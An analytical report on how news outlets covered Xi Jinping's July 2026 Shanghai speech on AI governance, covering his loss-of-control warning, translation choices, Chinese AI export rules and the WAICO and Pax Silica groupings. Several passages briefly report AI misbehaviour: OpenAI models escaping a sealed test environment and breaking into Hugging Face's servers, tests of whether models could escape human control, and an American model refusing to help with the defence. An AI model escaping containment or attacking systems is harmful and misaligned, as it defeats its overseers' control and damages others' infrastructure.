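Reuters placed the remarks low in its story. In AsiaOne's copy, they come in the eleventh and twelfth paragraphs, after Pax Silica, the "AI Iron Curtain" and Kimi K3. In the third paragraph, Reuters called the speech Xi's "clearest articulation yet" of China's ambition to shape AI governance. Reuters therefore thought Xi had been unusually clear about two subjects, and wrote its headline about the one that involved the United States.

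Reuters also reported Xi's closing call to prevent loss of control, and added that he warned of autonomous systems that "could evade human oversight and control". Xi did not describe such systems. The addition reasonably explains the term "loss of control" to readers who don't know it, but attributing it to Xi makes his concern sound more specific than it is in his text.

DW quoted the risk passage directly, marking a cut in the middle with an ellipsis. The missing words are about strengthening security and preventing "abuses and malicious use". Without them, Xi seems to be talking only about controlling AI systems, not about people who might misuse them. DW probably made the cut for length.

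| Source | What it included about risk from the second observation |
|---|---|
| Official English text | The whole passage |
| Chinese Foreign Ministry | Nearly all of it, without a sentence calling AI a "trusted tool" |
| DW | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control, in a direct quotation |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne | Human control, early warning and emergency response |
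| Xinhua's English summary | Risk awareness and human control, briefly |
| Global Times | Risk awareness and human control, in nearly the same words as Xinhua |
| AP, in Fortune | Nothing |

Xinhua's summary left out the inherent and secondary risks, the early warning systems and the closing call about loss of control. Botswana's government newspaper reprinted it the next day as Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* [sic] (2026). Renmin University of China (2026) posted a similar report from Global Times. Another short item, Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), included Xi's four opening questions but none of his answers. One of the questions was about security when algorithms take part in decisions.

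But Chinese state media did report the warning. People's Daily (2026) printed the text of the speech in its overseas edition on 18 July, and state radio's Korean service ran an item on the warning headlined *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026), or "President Xi Jinping: AI must be under human control". The service had split the speech into several short items, including one on understanding between civilisations and one on shared prosperity, so almost any passage could have become a headline.

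Russian state media also gave the subject prominence. RIA Novosti had published a story by 10:49 AM Shanghai time, before RTHK or AFP, under the headline *Си Цзиньпин призвал усиливать осведомленность о рисках развития ИИ* ("Xi Jinping called for greater awareness of the risks of AI development", 2026). Sputnik's *AI Development Must Not Harm Diversity of Civilizations* (2026), published that afternoon, wrongly linked two of Xi's points by reporting that AI must not undermine the diversity of civilisations "so that AI remains under human control". Xi made these points separately, and protecting national cultures would not keep AI under human control.

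Coverage of the warning varied within both the Western and Chinese media. Reuters, AFP and DW included at least part of it, but AP did not. Chinese state radio put it in a Korean-language headline, while Xinhua gave it only half a sentence in English.

Some reports probably left out Xi's warning because they had other news to cover. When Li Qiang spoke at the 2025 conference, Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) opened with his warning that countries must weigh AI development against its security risks. The organisation he proposed was then only an idea. A year later, 29 governments had signed up to it, Xi had come in person and Moonshot had released a very large model, so reporters had more to fit into a short article.

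### What the Chinese text says about loss of control

Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control", *shikong* (失控) in Chinese. The word comes near the end of the speech, and the official English version also says "loss of control". The bilingual text on the site of Yunnan province's foreign affairs office shows that the request to "prevent abuses and malicious use", in the second observation, is a separate clause and not a softer translation of *shikong*.

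| Chinese | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 防范滥用恶用 (second observation) | guard against misuse and malicious use | "prevent abuses and malicious use" |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 (closing passage) | the more promptly we must improve measures to guard against loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" |
| 内生和衍生风险 (second observation) | endogenous and derived risks | "inherent and secondary risks" |
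| 发展和安全并重 (on China's record) | equal weight on development and security | "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" |

The two clauses describe different dangers. Misuse requires a person, such as a criminal who uses a model to write malware, whereas a system can get out of control without anyone intending it. In the second observation, the demand for human control comes straight after the clause on misuse, so a reader could take it to mean keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The closing passage makes that interpretation less plausible, but the English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits that passage. Anyone who relied on that account would not know that Xi had mentioned loss of control.

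A reader of the full English text misses less. In the Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must regulate it and the more promptly they must improve their safeguards. The official translation mentions the speed and lists the duties, but omits that the duties grow with the speed. This omission matters because AI changes month by month, but it doesn't reverse the meaning of the warning.

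The official English translation changes the meaning more in Xi's remarks on China's own record. In Chinese, he said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and illustrated this balance with a horse that runs both fast and steadily. The English version keeps the horse image but replaces the claim of equal weight with a statement that China "lays great emphasis" on safety and security, which makes China sound more cautious than in the original.

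The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, also links the two parts of the second observation. Xi used it for AI that is "secure and controllable", and again when he said governments should not overstretch national security. The official English keeps this link by using "secure" and "security" throughout. Translating the word as "safety" for AI and "security" for governments would make the change of subject seem more abrupt than it sounded in Chinese.

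### What specialists made of the warning

Arcesati thought the mention of loss of control was new, but she noted that "controllability", long a theme of Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi had warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, while discussing future technologies in general. His Shanghai speech was the first known time he applied the idea to AI specifically, though he may have done so earlier, because outsiders see only summaries of what he tells the Politburo.

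She did not conclude that China's leaders share foreign researchers' worries about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Her best evidence that Xi might share them was the phrase "inherent and secondary risks". An inherent risk, or more literally an endogenous one, comes from inside the system, so Xi could have meant flaws in how models are designed. This is weak evidence, since he gave no examples.

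Arcesati also pointed to an essay that the Party's leading theory journal had published the day before. She read it as suggesting a wider idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. A country whose citizens let software make too many of their decisions could fail by that standard, even if the software worked as intended. She wrote that Western debates put more emphasis on superintelligence as a threat to human existence.

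Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group focused more on where Xi put the warning. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully in a list. This time it filled most of the second of Xi's four observations. Xi had also given AI safety more attention a few days earlier, at a national science and technology conference. Lu called this "a subtle but meaningful posture shift".

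Lu attributed the shift to improvements in Chinese models. Until those models approached the frontier, she argued, officials in Beijing could treat the dangers of the most powerful systems as someone else's problem and regulate applications instead. They also had a foreign audience to reassure, including the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a 2025 call for binding international limits on AI. Lu left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic", and noted that China still placed only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems that developers build applications on.

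Officials draft such texts carefully, so where a topic appears is decent evidence of its priority. But the explicit reference to loss of control still came near the end, where Lu says safety used to appear.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China read the passage mainly as an instruction to Chinese regulators, because Xi had asked for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response. She expected China to require more testing before release and set stricter limits on what companies can publish, even though Xi was not ready to give up on open source.

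By December 2026, Schaefer's forecast of stricter rules on releases looked partly right. Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. In September the government had also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly added loss-of-control risks. This addition is the closest match between Xi's words and a later policy. But the framework is a policy document and the legislation was still a plan, so neither amounts to the stricter rules Schaefer predicted.

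Thorbecke reported that companies had acted too. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of severe risks, the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, a direct test for the danger Xi mentioned. Thorbecke also cited an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31.

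It is hard to say how much of this followed from the speech. Thorbecke attributed the pressure to debates abroad and, increasingly, to concerns from within China, where a Shanghai laboratory had tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of control. A Chinese company that wants foreign customers would have reason to publish a safety report whatever Xi had said. Still, executives in China pay attention to what he says, and the speech made the subject safer to raise.

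### Whose control

*China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London research institute Chatham House, argued that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. It also described China as resisting AI that trains itself until no one can control it.

"Party control" would mistranslate Xi's phrase. He said *renlei*, humanity, and was asking other governments to keep AI under human control too, most of which are not run by a Communist Party. But it is hard to dispute that the Party would exercise that control inside China. A Chinese regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power against one that gives unwelcome answers about politics, and Xi does not distinguish between these uses in his text.

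Thorbecke argued that the Party's interest in control gives officials a selfish reason to prevent runaway AI. They may dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering, she said, but machines that nobody can direct could weaken the Party's hold on power. This seems right, because a government that dislikes losing control of newspapers is unlikely to accept losing control of software that can act on its own.

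An earlier commentary, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), noted Xi's call for human control but argued that Beijing, like Washington, was concentrating on who may have AI models and not on what the models do. Xi's pledges support this criticism. He promised training places, cooperation centres and an early-warning system for storms for other countries, but nothing for testing models or for research into controlling them.

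The same commentary described an incident reported in the week after the speech, in which OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reporters in Shanghai on 17 July had no such example to illustrate Xi's warning. A week later, they could have explained much more easily why a head of state was talking about loss of control, and the warning would have been harder to leave out.

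### The phrase in Washington and Shenzhen

AP omitted Xi's demand that AI stay under human control in July, but several outlets put it in their headlines when he repeated it in September. During a state visit to Washington on 24 September, Xi said that the United States and China had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), published in Singapore, began its headline with the phrase. Alfianto's (2026) *Bertemu Trump, Xi Jinping Minta AI Tetap Berada di Bawah Kendali Manusia* put the demand in an Indonesian headline, and a headline on Moneycontrol's Hindi site called it Xi's big message in front of Trump.

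Xi's position had barely changed since Shanghai, but he was now speaking beside Trump, who had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times took the post as a sign of Trump's continued opposition to guardrails. The newspaper could present a disagreement between the two presidents, whereas in Shanghai Xi had nobody on stage to disagree with.

Xinhua's Chinese account of the September talks used slightly different words from the speech. At the talks, Xi said people should maintain *guankong* over AI technology, a word that combines management with control and sounds more regulatory. He also said the two countries should work together to prevent misuse and malicious use, both of which he had mentioned in Shanghai. The account does not mention loss of control.

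Xi repeated a clause from his Shanghai speech on 19 November, when he met Trump in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, he said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Chinese wording of the last clause, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, is identical to that in the July speech.

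The matching wording is good evidence that the phrase was not written only for a conference audience. Officials kept it in their account of Xi's meeting with the American president, which included only one sentence of his remarks on AI. The match is weaker evidence that Beijing had grown more worried, because Chinese officials habitually reuse approved wording, and they did not bring back the more alarming *shikong*.

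The account also does not show that Trump agreed. Thorbecke quoted the line as China's summary of the AI talks, which could suggest a joint conclusion. The Chinese text attributes it only to Xi, at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. The separate paragraph on what both sides agreed does not mention AI. Trump's paragraph lists "super intelligence", his administration's current name for AI, among areas for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

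Trump told reporters that he and Xi agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", Thorbecke reported, but Trump gave no details. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said the leaders agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account contains nothing about military AI. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, a report for the technology site TechRadar, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

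Bessent was using the term "human control" in an older, military sense. In October, CCTV reminded viewers that the US and Chinese presidents had affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover more than nuclear weapons, although Thorbecke called it the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. It would not address most of Xi's July warning, since requiring a person to approve a military strike would not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment.

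## How reporters tested the promise of open-source AI

Xi addressed his call for open source to all countries and never promised that Chinese companies would keep publishing their models. Many reports nonetheless presented the call as China's offer to the world. Reuters tested that offer most directly by reporting, in its story on the speech, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models.

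Quartz (2026), an American business site, opened its story by saying Xi had framed China as "the leading advocate for open-source AI". But none of Xi's specific pledges in the speech concerned releasing models. Global Times reporters Ma and Zhang included a different line in their opening paragraph, that China was "ready to be more open". This could refer to trade or scientific exchange as easily as to AI models.

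In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traced the phrase "open source and openness" to China's 2017 AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Webster thought the phrase now did refer to open weights, among other things, but warned against treating one line as a decision. In his next observation, Xi called for security and control, and Beijing had not yet worked out how to balance these with openness.

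Webster found the releases Beijing had allowed more revealing. The Chinese government can stop a company from releasing a model, through the law or by other means. It had allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

### The talks about foreign access

On 7 July, ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met large technology companies to discuss restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Nusca (2026) wrote in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, published in Fortune's technology newsletter, that the talks covered both open and closed models. The newsletter misnamed Z.ai as "X.ai", which looks like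 the name of Elon Musk's American company. Nine days after the newsletter, Fortune used the phrase "olive branch" in its headline on the speech.

Reuters's 17 July report mentioned the talks directly after covering the launch of Kimi K3, and described a "growing tension" between China's promotion of open source and its national security agenda. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters said only that Beijing was "weighing" restrictions. But the speech didn't mention the talks, so Reuters's paragraph about them helped readers judge Xi's words more than another quotation would have.

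There were at least two explanations for the talks. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggested that Beijing wanted the same power as Washington, which was working with American companies to control who could use dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos. Semafor said both countries were putting a "silicon curtain" around their best technology, and noted that limits could undermine China's claim to offer poorer countries a tool for development. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati said it was unclear whether officials feared unsafe AI or leaks of Chinese know-how.

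The Financial Times gave more weight to the leakage of Chinese technology. The Hoover Institution's reading list dates the newspaper's story to 21 July and credits it to Zijing Wu and Ryan McMorrow. They reported that regulators were asking companies how to stop the West from acquiring advanced Chinese technology and "star start-ups". *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips FT reports*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, attributed the account to two people involved in the discussions. One question for Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu was whether foreign users should be able to download their model weights, according to Chatham House's summary. Chatham House thought that limits would make Chinese models less popular.

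A ban on foreign downloads would contradict Xi's appeal much more plainly than a ban on selling start-ups to Western buyers, because a government can block those sales and still let the companies give their models away.

Reporters writing on the day of the speech could not have used the Financial Times story, but they could have used the earlier Reuters story. Zheng could also have used the Reuters story for the DW analysis published on 21 July. The analysis repeated Chinese state media's message that China "does not pursue technological blockades" and did not mention either set of talks.

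However, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, an American organisation that studies Asia, wrote that the heads of Chinese AI laboratories at the conference reported no government pressure to close their models (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). He offered three possible explanations: the laboratories did not know about the plans, officials disagreed, or the restrictions would be narrower than a general move to closed models.

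### How Kimi K3 served two stories

Reporters used Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 as a concrete example of open AI, but in opposite ways. Global Times presented it as an example of Chinese generosity. Its August article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* stressed that anyone could download the model. The newspaper also called Kimi K3 a member of the "China team" and counted Chinese patent applicants, so its account of sharing was partly about national strength.

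Semafor mentioned the launch right after Xi's call for open models, in a summary that began with a challenge to American dominance. Reuters presented Kimi K3 as part of rapid Chinese gains against OpenAI and Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal stated the commercial threat most clearly. Its headline for a Christopher Mims column, published on the day of the speech, described the wider availability of AI as good for China and "Not Great for OpenAI and Anthropic".

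Many of these reports gave Kimi K3's parameter count. The AP report on PBS wrongly called this figure "one of the measurements of an AI model's capability". Parameter count measures a model's size, and a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one. Chatham House gave better evidence of Kimi K3's ability by reporting that it placed third, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, on the Vals Index, which ranks models by test results.

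Both stories can be true, because a free model that saves its users money may also take customers from companies that charge. Bloomberg's report of 18 July, republished by Advisor Perspectives, described this conflict in the United States. In April, American lawmakers had opened inquiries into Airbnb and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor, over their use of Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, defended using Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and said that no user data went to foreign entities. The report also quoted a forecast that losing access to Chinese models would eliminate American companies' cost savings, but only until Google, Meta and others caught up, perhaps in three to six months.

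Samm Sacks of New America knew that Kimi K3 had caused a "firestorm" among American policymakers, but she found Moonshot's booth at the conference rather bare. Its staff were offering visitors a chance to win free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, for following Moonshot on social media. This looks like an ordinary start-up trying to find customers. It fits neither story especially well, though a company can want customers and still be useful to its government.

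### Dependence, cost and the user's interest

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thought open source gave Beijing a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on Chinese technology, especially while the United States offered few cheap open alternatives. But she said the policy might not last, because the best models are so expensive to train that companies will be tempted to keep them closed and charge for them, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release.

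Rogier Creemers of Leiden University agreed that China wanted overseas markets for its technology. He told DW that Chinese models were "quite open in weight, but slightly less open in source". A developer who has the weights but not the training data and code cannot rebuild the model or fully check what went into it. Headlines that call these models "open source" therefore slightly overstate what users get. Still, Zheng reported that leading Chinese models came with MIT licences, which allow people to modify and sell them.

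Kristy Loke, a research fellow who contributed to the Asia Society report, gave the most favourable interpretation. She argued that openness had become a long-term strategy for China, and that American restrictions since 2018 had helped produce it. Faced with sanctions on the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei, Beijing decided to build core technology at home while keeping its links with innovators abroad. DeepSeek's success then strengthened the case for openness. Loke expected officials to prohibit clear misuse and test risky models, and saw little reason for them to ban open releases altogether.

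Loke's history is convincing, but she also wrote that whether future Chinese AI takes the form of open weights is "almost beside the point". In her view, China could keep its commitment by sharing know-how and infrastructure instead. This makes the commitment very hard to test. A company that had built its product on downloadable Chinese models would also care a great deal if the downloads stopped.

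A cheap model that anyone can download is useful whatever its maker or its maker's government wants, which is one reply to suspicion about China's motives. In an example Loke described, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, an American model refused to help with the defence, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did the work instead.

The reply also answers the charge of dependence fairly well. A user who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if China later changes its policy. Users of closed models don't have that protection, as foreign customers learned when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off their access to its latest models. The order has since been reversed, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited a Politico report that American executives feared it would damage their sales pitch abroad.

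But a saved copy soon falls behind, because AI models improve every few months. IAPP also gave the sceptical view that countries adopting Chinese models may tie themselves to the design and hardware those models require. Hardware is a problem for poor countries in any case, since running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment, as Webster noted. Even if the weights are free, many of the governments Xi was addressing would still have to rent computers, quite possibly from a Chinese company.

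### The export rules of October

The talks led to a formal proposal three months after the speech. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, which proposed export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concerned AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment. Exporters immediately had to start registering certain transfers, such as sales of patents and licences for use abroad.

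The ministry's spokesperson defended the proposal in Xi's own words. In a question-and-answer text from CCTV News, the spokesperson said China would encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", the phrase Webster had traced to 2017, and spoke of keeping AI under human control. The spokesperson also said the rules were not aimed at any country. By contrast, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) mentioned competition with Washington in its first sentence.

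The ministry's explanations, which Xinhua reported in more detail, show that the draft treats different ways of sharing AI very differently.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use a restricted model through a website, app or programming interface | No export licence |
| Publishes restricted AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, granted almost at once |
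| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Licence, with easier terms if the company owns the cloud service |
| Exports technology that is already public | No export licence |
| Exports AI technology for generating malicious code | Prohibited |

The controls are much narrower than a ban on foreign access, so Graylin's third explanation now looks best. The ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among WAICO's members, which AsiaOne did not report. The controls would not cover models that companies had already published.

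Still, under the draft, openly releasing a restricted technology would count as an export and need official permission. That permission may be a formality now, but the government could make it harder to get without writing a new law. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply of models but was making clear that it could.

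The proposal also weakens Xi's complaint about countries that overstretch national security, since his own ministry was now citing national security to justify controls on AI. Graylin and colleagues had noted before the draft appeared that Beijing might adopt the kind of restrictions it condemned. A Chinese official could reply that the proposed ban covers tools for writing malicious software, which few people would call overstretching national security. That reply is less convincing for the licensing of large models in general.

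### What companies released afterwards

Open releases continued while the ministries collected comments. On 22 October, six days after the requirement took effect, a CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). The same day, EconoTimes covered the proposal and Z.ai's newest downloadable model in one headline, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

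Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It published the model's weights on 4 November, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face. Raschka calculated that K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December and about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

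Moonshot had first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above the previous model's 33. The change addressed the same danger as the October draft, though Moonshot may have made it for its own reasons. It also shows how limited such precautions can be, since anyone could now download a model much better at hacking than the one Moonshot had launched during Xi's visit.

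Alibaba, by contrast, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). This fits Schaefer's argument that costs push companies toward closed models, but it is weak evidence that Beijing had turned against openness. Alibaba was already keeping some models closed in July, when the laboratory heads who spoke to Graylin called this a business decision. Alibaba also owns a large share of Moonshot, so it can profit from an open model while charging for a closed one.

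The October draft may give other companies a small reason to copy Alibaba. Under the draft, a company needs an export licence to give away a restricted model's weights, but not to sell foreigners online access to the model.

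## What analysts said about rival US and Chinese AI blocs

In its draft export rules of October, China promised easier terms for cooperation among WAICO's members. This gives governments a practical reason to join, and it supports the claim, which several outlets made in July with less evidence, that AI was dividing the world into American and Chinese camps. By December 2026 the two camps shared almost no members. But most countries had joined neither, many members kept ties with both, and the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI with each other.

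### Who said the world was splitting

George Chen, the Asia Group consultant whom AP, Reuters, Nikkei and the Straits Times all quoted on the speech, gave the bluntest assessment. In his newsletter issue *AI Diplomacy Divides the World*, Chen (2026) wrote that the rise of Pax Silica and WAICO had split the world into rival camps, "likely forcing nations to choose sides".

Chen's newsletter is dated 16 July, the day before the speech, but it opens with Xi's proverb about the single string and his line about the solo performance. Xi spoke in Shanghai on the morning of the 17th, when it was late evening on the 16th in Washington, so the date is probably American and Chen probably wrote after hearing the speech. His argument depended little on the speech, because he wrote that the two groupings had divided the world, and both existed before Xi spoke.

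Chen was more careful with AP. Besides comparing WAICO with Pax Silica, he told Ng and Chan that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology" and that the speech signalled China could be a reliable partner for developing countries. Neither these remarks nor his comment to Reuters about China leading the world implies that other governments must choose between the US and China, since a country can welcome a second reliable supplier and keep buying from the first.

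Reuters attributed two of its broader judgements to "analysts", but the only analysts it named were Chen and Alfredo Montufar-Helu. Montufar-Helu described the leader of the world's second most powerful country "standing up and laying out China's view on AI" while China was still making technological gains. He did not mention rival camps in the remarks Reuters quoted.

Other outlets repeated the idea without citing an analyst. *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026), from the emerging-markets business news service bne IntelliNews, described WAICO as setting up "a direct rivalry" with the AI Opportunity Statement. On the afternoon of the speech, the South China Morning Post published *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions* (Mbachu, 2026), with a subheading about whether the world would choose Washington's market-driven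 approach or Beijing's open-source one. The subheading described the Chinese approach as aiming to be "accessible and safe" but included no similar praise for the American one.

Olcott and Leahy (2026) began their Financial Times report on the speech by writing that Xi had put forward an alternative vision for developing AI worldwide. This is milder than Chen's claim, because countries can adopt parts of an alternative without giving up what they have. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran the report in Arabic on 29 July under a headline meaning "China uses AI diplomacy". Three weeks later, it ran a Financial Times column by Lee (2026) that also began with the speech and with Xi presenting China as a leader.

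Western reports in July that mentioned rival camps relied mostly on one consultant and on reporters' own judgement, though Chen may still have been right.

Specialists who wrote at more length tended to make different comparisons. Samm Sacks had spoken of a "propaganda win" for China, a claim about reputation. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a group linked to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, also compared WAICO with GPAI.

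GPAI is a closer match to WAICO than Pax Silica is, since it also deals with how governments should manage AI. But it fits poorly with the idea of two camps, because Brazil, Senegal and Serbia had all joined GPAI before they signed WAICO's founding agreement.

### Which countries joined

By the day of the speech, 29 countries had signed the agreement, including China and 28 others it had recruited. AP wrote that 29 countries "signed an agreement with China", which sounds like 30 in all. But Xinhua reported that representatives of 29 countries signed, that foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and that "the other countries" included Kazakhstan and Russia. SESEC's list of 29 founders also includes China.

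| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July | Joined by the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 3: Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | 10: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | 3: Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
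| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | 1: Dominica |
| Europe | 2: Belarus, Serbia | 1: Georgia |

Chatham House described all 29 founders as countries of the Global South. That is true of most of them, but only a very loose definition would include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. The group does not look like a political alliance either. Cuba and Russia are long-standing opponents of Washington, while Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya do a lot of business with both the United States and China.

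According to a Chinese estimate cited by SESEC, WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China, Russia and Brazil account for much of both. AI capacity is even more unevenly spread, with one member that makes leading AI systems and many that will mostly use them. In *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, a report for the Hong Kong financial magazine The Asset, Starr (2026) compared the founders with a British ranking of countries by AI capacity. China came second, and the only other founders in the top 30 were Malaysia (24th), Brazil (25th) and Russia (29th).

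Reuters counted 35 countries behind the American-led AI Opportunity Statement and compared that number with WAICO's 29. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the governments committed themselves to very different things. WAICO has a treaty, a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The American-led text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is a short list of shared wishes. The signatories "express our desire" for an approach that favours innovation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and want to "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".

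A government gives up almost nothing by signing such a statement. The signatories did not mention China or agree to stay out of other organisations, and they supported both open and closed-source models as long as the models are "trusted". That word could later be used to exclude Chinese models, but the signatories did not define it.

### Kazakhstan and the overlap

Reuters reported in July that Kazakhstan was the only country in both the AI Opportunity Statement and WAICO. It attributed this to "a person familiar with the U.S. position", who argued that the small overlap showed most of Washington's partners had not endorsed Beijing's initiative. The person had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

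Later reports attributed less of the claim to its source. bne IntelliNews credited the person with the fact about Kazakhstan but made the argument in its own voice, writing that such a small overlap "points to broad reluctance" among American partners. By mid-August, Reuters itself described Kazakhstan, without attribution, as the only country known to have joined both.

The claim is probably correct. Japan's published text of the statement does not list the signatories, so readers cannot use it to check the 35. But Starr printed lists of Pax Silica's 24 members in July and WAICO's founders, and Kazakhstan is the only name on both.

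The argument about reluctance is weaker. It came when WAICO was a day old, so American partners had had little time to show any reluctance. Many of them also have little use for what WAICO offers. Germany, for example, does not need Chinese training places. Lesotho has no advanced chip industry to bring to Pax Silica.

Only one country signed up to both groups, which is still noticeably fewer than chance would predict. If 29 and 35 countries had signed at random from the UN's 193 members, about five would have ended up in both. The American source presented the overlap figure as a sign of loyalty to Washington. It is also the best numerical evidence for two blocs, although the gap between rich and poor countries could explain much of it.

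By the same figures, roughly 120 UN members belonged to neither WAICO nor the group behind the American statement, even after WAICO grew to 38 members. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the opening ceremony in Shanghai, but his country was not among WAICO's first 37 members or on Starr's list for Pax Silica.

### Members that want both

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, Xinhua reported. A month earlier, the United States had celebrated Kazakhstan as the first Central Asian country to join Pax Silica. Both powers want Kazakhstan's critical minerals, so it can sign up with each of them.

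Indonesia argued most directly that a country could belong to WAICO without taking sides. Airlangga Hartarto, its coordinating minister for economic affairs, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different orientations and priorities, according to Starr. Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica, so the claim was still untested. Brazil's government gave practical reasons for joining WAICO, bne IntelliNews reported. It wanted to narrow gaps in access to AI, coordinate strategy with other members and pursue joint research, including on open-source systems.

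Russia's motives were partly commercial. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told reporters that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models and that Moscow hoped to use WAICO to promote Russian AI abroad. If it succeeds, Russia will take some customers that Chinese companies wanted, even though both countries dislike American dominance.

Xi's pledges extended to countries in the supposed US bloc. He promised cooperation centres with six regional bodies, and several Pax Silica members belong to them. India is in BRICS, Singapore and the Philippines are in ASEAN, and Qatar is in the Arab League. If China had wanted to reward only its own bloc, it could have offered the centres to WAICO members.

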